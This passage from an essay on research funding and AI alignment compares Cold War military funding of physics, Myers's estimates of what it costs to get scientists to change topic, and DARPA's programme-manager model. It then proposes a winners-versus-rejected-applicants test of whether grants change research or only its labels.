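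For alignment, this history suggests that new terms such as "super intelligence" will mostly change how researchers describe their work. Years of demands for milestones could change the work itself. AI Forge requires a demonstration after 12 months, so it might have that effect if it lasts long enough for professors to plan around it.

### Forman, Kevles and the direction of physics

The military provided 96% of the money for university physics in the United States in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to figures from the historian Paul Forman cited in Kaiser's *Cold War Classroom* (2020). Forman argued in 1987 that this money had redirected physics towards techniques and devices that the armed forces could use. In his view, the military had changed what physicists were curious about, even though they thought they were following their own curiosity.

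Daniel Kevles, another historian, agreed about the scale of the funding. His *Cold war and hot physics* described defence agencies as the main funders of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957. But he rejected the idea that physics had a true course from which the military could divert it, arguing that physics is whatever physicists do. He also stressed that physicists influenced the government in turn, by advising it on which technologies to pursue.

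*Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) examined the papers of scientists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, two of the fields that Forman's supporters cite most often. It found that they had worked on military devices and fundamental problems at the same time. This counts against the claim that devices simply crowded out deeper questions, but it can't show how the scientists would have divided their time if someone else had paid them.

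The main difficulty in this dispute is that when 98% of the money comes from one kind of source, almost no physicists with other funding are left for comparison. Kevles has a good objection to the word "distortion", since nobody can say what undistorted physics would look like. But his objection doesn't answer the narrower question of whether physicists would have chosen different topics under a different funder.

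Alignment researchers have a wider choice of funders, so the two views lead to testable predictions. If Forman is right, researchers who move from charity money to defence money should increasingly study operators, vehicles and battlefields while believing that they chose these subjects freely. If Kevles is right, researchers should visibly influence the calls for proposals. The popularity of safe autonomy among applicants to NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is already some evidence for Kevles's view. On the other side, NASA's rover problems came so directly from its missions that the researchers would probably have chosen different examples under another funder.

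Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, apply Forman's concern to AI. They studied the Defense Department's calls for research from 2007 to 2023 and argue that even funding for basic research enlists academics in military aims. The calls are useful evidence of what the department wanted, but finding out whether the academics changed direction would require data on their work before and after they took the money.

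### Myers's estimate of the cost of changing topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) estimates how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they work on. It uses records from the NIH, which funds most of its research through open competitions but sometimes publishes a call on a particular topic. Scientists can ignore these calls and apply for ordinary grants, so whether they respond indicates how willing they are to change direction.

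According to ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, Myers used data from 2002 to 2009 to measure how similar each call was to each scientist's existing work. He compared the wording of the scientist's earlier abstracts with the call's research objectives, taking shared terms as a sign of similar science. He then looked at how the decision to apply varied with that similarity and with the money on offer.

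A simplified version of the scientist's choice is to answer the targeted call if

p₁G₁ − C > p₀G₀

Here G₁ is the value of the targeted grant, p₁ is her chance of winning it, and G₀ and p₀ are the corresponding values for an ordinary grant. C is the cost to her of changing topic, including the time spent learning a new subject. Suppose she has a 20% chance of winning an ordinary grant worth $1.5 million, which makes it worth $300,000 on average. A targeted grant of $2.5 million with the same odds is worth $500,000 on average, so she should apply for it if changing topic would cost her less than $200,000.

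Her decision also depends on competition. If few scientists know the new subject, her chance of winning might rise to 30%, which would make the targeted grant worth $750,000 on average. An economist who ignored her rivals might conclude that she didn't mind changing topic, when she applied only because she had a better chance of winning. Myers therefore used a model in which each scientist considers who else is likely to apply.

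Myers found that scientists respond much more readily to funding calls close to their existing work. In a 2018 version of the paper (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which he considered a qualitatively small change, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), he wrote that scientists would expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%. That is far more than NIH pays under any of its common types of grant.

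The 2018 estimate implies that a scientist started with about $333,000 a year, since quadrupling that amount adds $1 million. Most alignment grants are about this size. NSF's Foundation projects could receive up to $267,000 a year and its Synergy projects up to $375,000, while the average Alignment Project award is worth about $300,000 a year if it lasts two years. If Myers's figures applied to AI, these grants would attract people already working on something similar and would seldom persuade others to change subject.

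The first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards fit that prediction well, since specialists in safe autonomy had to change their research direction only slightly. AI Forge's cap of $1.5 million for a single year is above the $1.33 million needed under Myers's estimate, but a professor who learns a new subject has to consider how to fund the second year.

These comparisons are rough. Switching topics should be easier in theoretical work than in medicine, because a biologist may have to replace equipment, animals and trained staff, while a mathematician who takes up alignment may need little more than time to read. The difference may be smaller for experiments on large AI models, which need a great deal of computing.

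Myers's measure also depends on wording. Some of the Alignment Project's economists are using their established theory of incentives to study AI memory. Their abstracts will look very different from their earlier ones, although their methods may have changed little. The measure can also understate a change in research, such as when a roboticist asks a new question in familiar terms.

AISI may have made it easier for researchers to switch topics by grouping its questions by academic subject, and this may attract more newcomers than a modest increase in the grant would. Targeted calls may be worthwhile even when it is expensive to get scientists to switch. Myers found that these calls may attract more productive scientists, whose extra output could more than make up for the expense.

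### Programme managers and research communities

DARPA's managers can influence scientists in ways other than offering larger grants. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues identify a flexible organisation and the wide authority of programme managers as two essential features of the "ARPA model".

They argue that the model suits mission-oriented research on a technology at the start of its "S-curve", when it is improving slowly, before it improves quickly and then levels off, and within a system that is bad at developing it. Early on, a manager can make a large difference by finding a promising idea that other funders have missed. Once companies are investing heavily in the technology, an agency's money adds much less. ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI for this reason.

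The ARPA model suits some parts of alignment. Research on groups of interacting AI agents, for example, has a practical purpose, is at an early stage and gets little attention. The model is less suited to questions such as what a machine should do when two people have equally good claims on it, because a manager would struggle to define success. It is therefore likely to favour problems that someone can turn into a test.

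DARPA's early work on speech recognition shows how much the choice of test matters. In 1971, Roberts started a five-year programme against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, committing $3 million a year. One system came close to the programme's goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled the details of the tests in advance, and after an argument about the results, DARPA ended the programme without the planned follow-on.

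DARPA and the researchers prepared the tests more carefully when large-scale funding resumed in 1984. Groups from several countries, including some that DARPA did not fund, took part in annual evaluations, and everyone quickly adopted the most successful techniques. This is fairly strong evidence that a funder can change how people work. The National Research Council adds that this process may have narrowed the range of approaches. A popular government test for deceptive AI could similarly lead the field to adopt the same techniques within a few years. If the test were flawed, many groups would be improving the wrong thing at once.

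Managers can also change who works with whom. *Rethinking the role of the state in technology development* (Fuchs, 2010) studied DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office from 1992 to 2008. It found that informal practices among the office's programme managers lasted even under a director whose reforms had led critics to declare the old DARPA dead. *A Role for the State in Influencing the Technological Frontier?* (Fuchs, 2015) describes how managers reorganise the networks among researchers to spot new directions and influence them in the military's interest.

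In the 1960s, ARPA's computing office brought its researchers together every year to present and debate their results, and held separate conferences for graduate students. Its contracts ran for several years, so students could rely on the money until they finished their doctorates. According to the National Research Council, many of them then took ARPA's methods into civilian work, since they couldn't expect to build their careers in the few departments that ARPA supported.

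Students probably cost the least to influence because they have no established subject to leave. A programme that pays for five doctorates may change a field more than a larger grant to one professor, though the results take longer to appear. Meetings can also help established researchers. For example, a psychologist who studies when pilots ask for help and an engineer who builds AI agents could work on the same oversight problem without either learning the other's subject from scratch.

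Roland describes the worry that ARPA's computing office hired from the same close community that it funded, and that people with other views of the field had little chance of being heard. Similarly, if a manager built a community around run-time assurance, the agency might be slow to fund anyone who thought the approach couldn't work for language models.

Fuchs explains how managers can influence scientists, but a case study can't show what those scientists would have done without the managers. Many of the scientists might have met anyway.

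### A test for influence and relabelling

The best way to find out whether funders change what scientists work on would be to compare how researchers' topics change after an award with how the topics of similar rejected applicants change over the same period. The most useful comparison is between applicants just above and just below the cut-off, because luck probably decided many of those cases.

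Let W₀ and W₁ be the share of the winners' papers that are about alignment before and after the decision, and let R₀ and R₁ be the same shares for the refused applicants. The effect of the award is then

(W₁ − W₀) − (R₁ − R₀)

Suppose the winners go from 10% to 40% and the rejected applicants from 10% to 30%. The winners rose by 30 percentage points, but the rejected applicants rose by 20 without the money, perhaps because the subject had become fashionable. The award accounts for the remaining 10 points.

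To detect relabelling, researchers would need to measure topics in two ways. They could classify each paper by the terms in its title and abstract, then remove those terms and the funding note and ask experts to classify the paper by its methods, experiments and references. If winners shifted topic by 10 points more than refused applicants on the first measure but hardly any more on the second, the award mostly changed how they described their work.

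The comparison would still miss the call's influence on refused applicants, who have already spent weeks thinking about the funder's question and may pursue it with other money. If the winners and the refused applicants both change direction because of the call, the formula gives an effect of zero. A third group of similar researchers who never applied would help to reveal this influence.

The closest published comparison concerns medical research. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared young scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant with others who narrowly won one. The researchers measured how much the keywords of each scientist's papers after the decision overlapped with those of their earlier papers. They found little evidence that a refusal had affected research direction within ten years. The p-value was above 0.7, so a difference this large would often arise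 by chance.

An ordinary NIH grant supports a project that the scientist proposed, so there was little reason to expect winners to change course. The result seems to suggest that such grants mostly pay for what scientists would have done anyway, but a call that names its topic might well have a larger effect. Keyword overlap also measures only how far someone's work has moved, so two groups that moved equally far in opposite directions could look the same.

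The Alignment Project would be a good place to try the full test. AISI funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted applicants, which leaves about 41 for comparison. Suppose each group's change in its share of alignment papers varies between applicants with a standard deviation of 30 points. Chance alone could then produce a difference of up to about

1.96 × 30 × √(1/60 + 1/41) ≈ 12 points

between the groups. A study of this size could therefore detect a large effect but would probably miss one of 5 points. Using only the applicants nearest the cut-off would make the comparison fairer but leave even fewer people in it.

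Outsiders can't easily compare funded applicants with those who narrowly missed funding, because agencies seldom name the applicants they refuse. AISI would have to run the comparison itself or share the data in confidence, then wait several years for enough papers to appear. DARPA's programmes would be harder to study even with full access, because DARPA's managers don't have to follow a panel's ranking and there may be no record of which refused teams came close.
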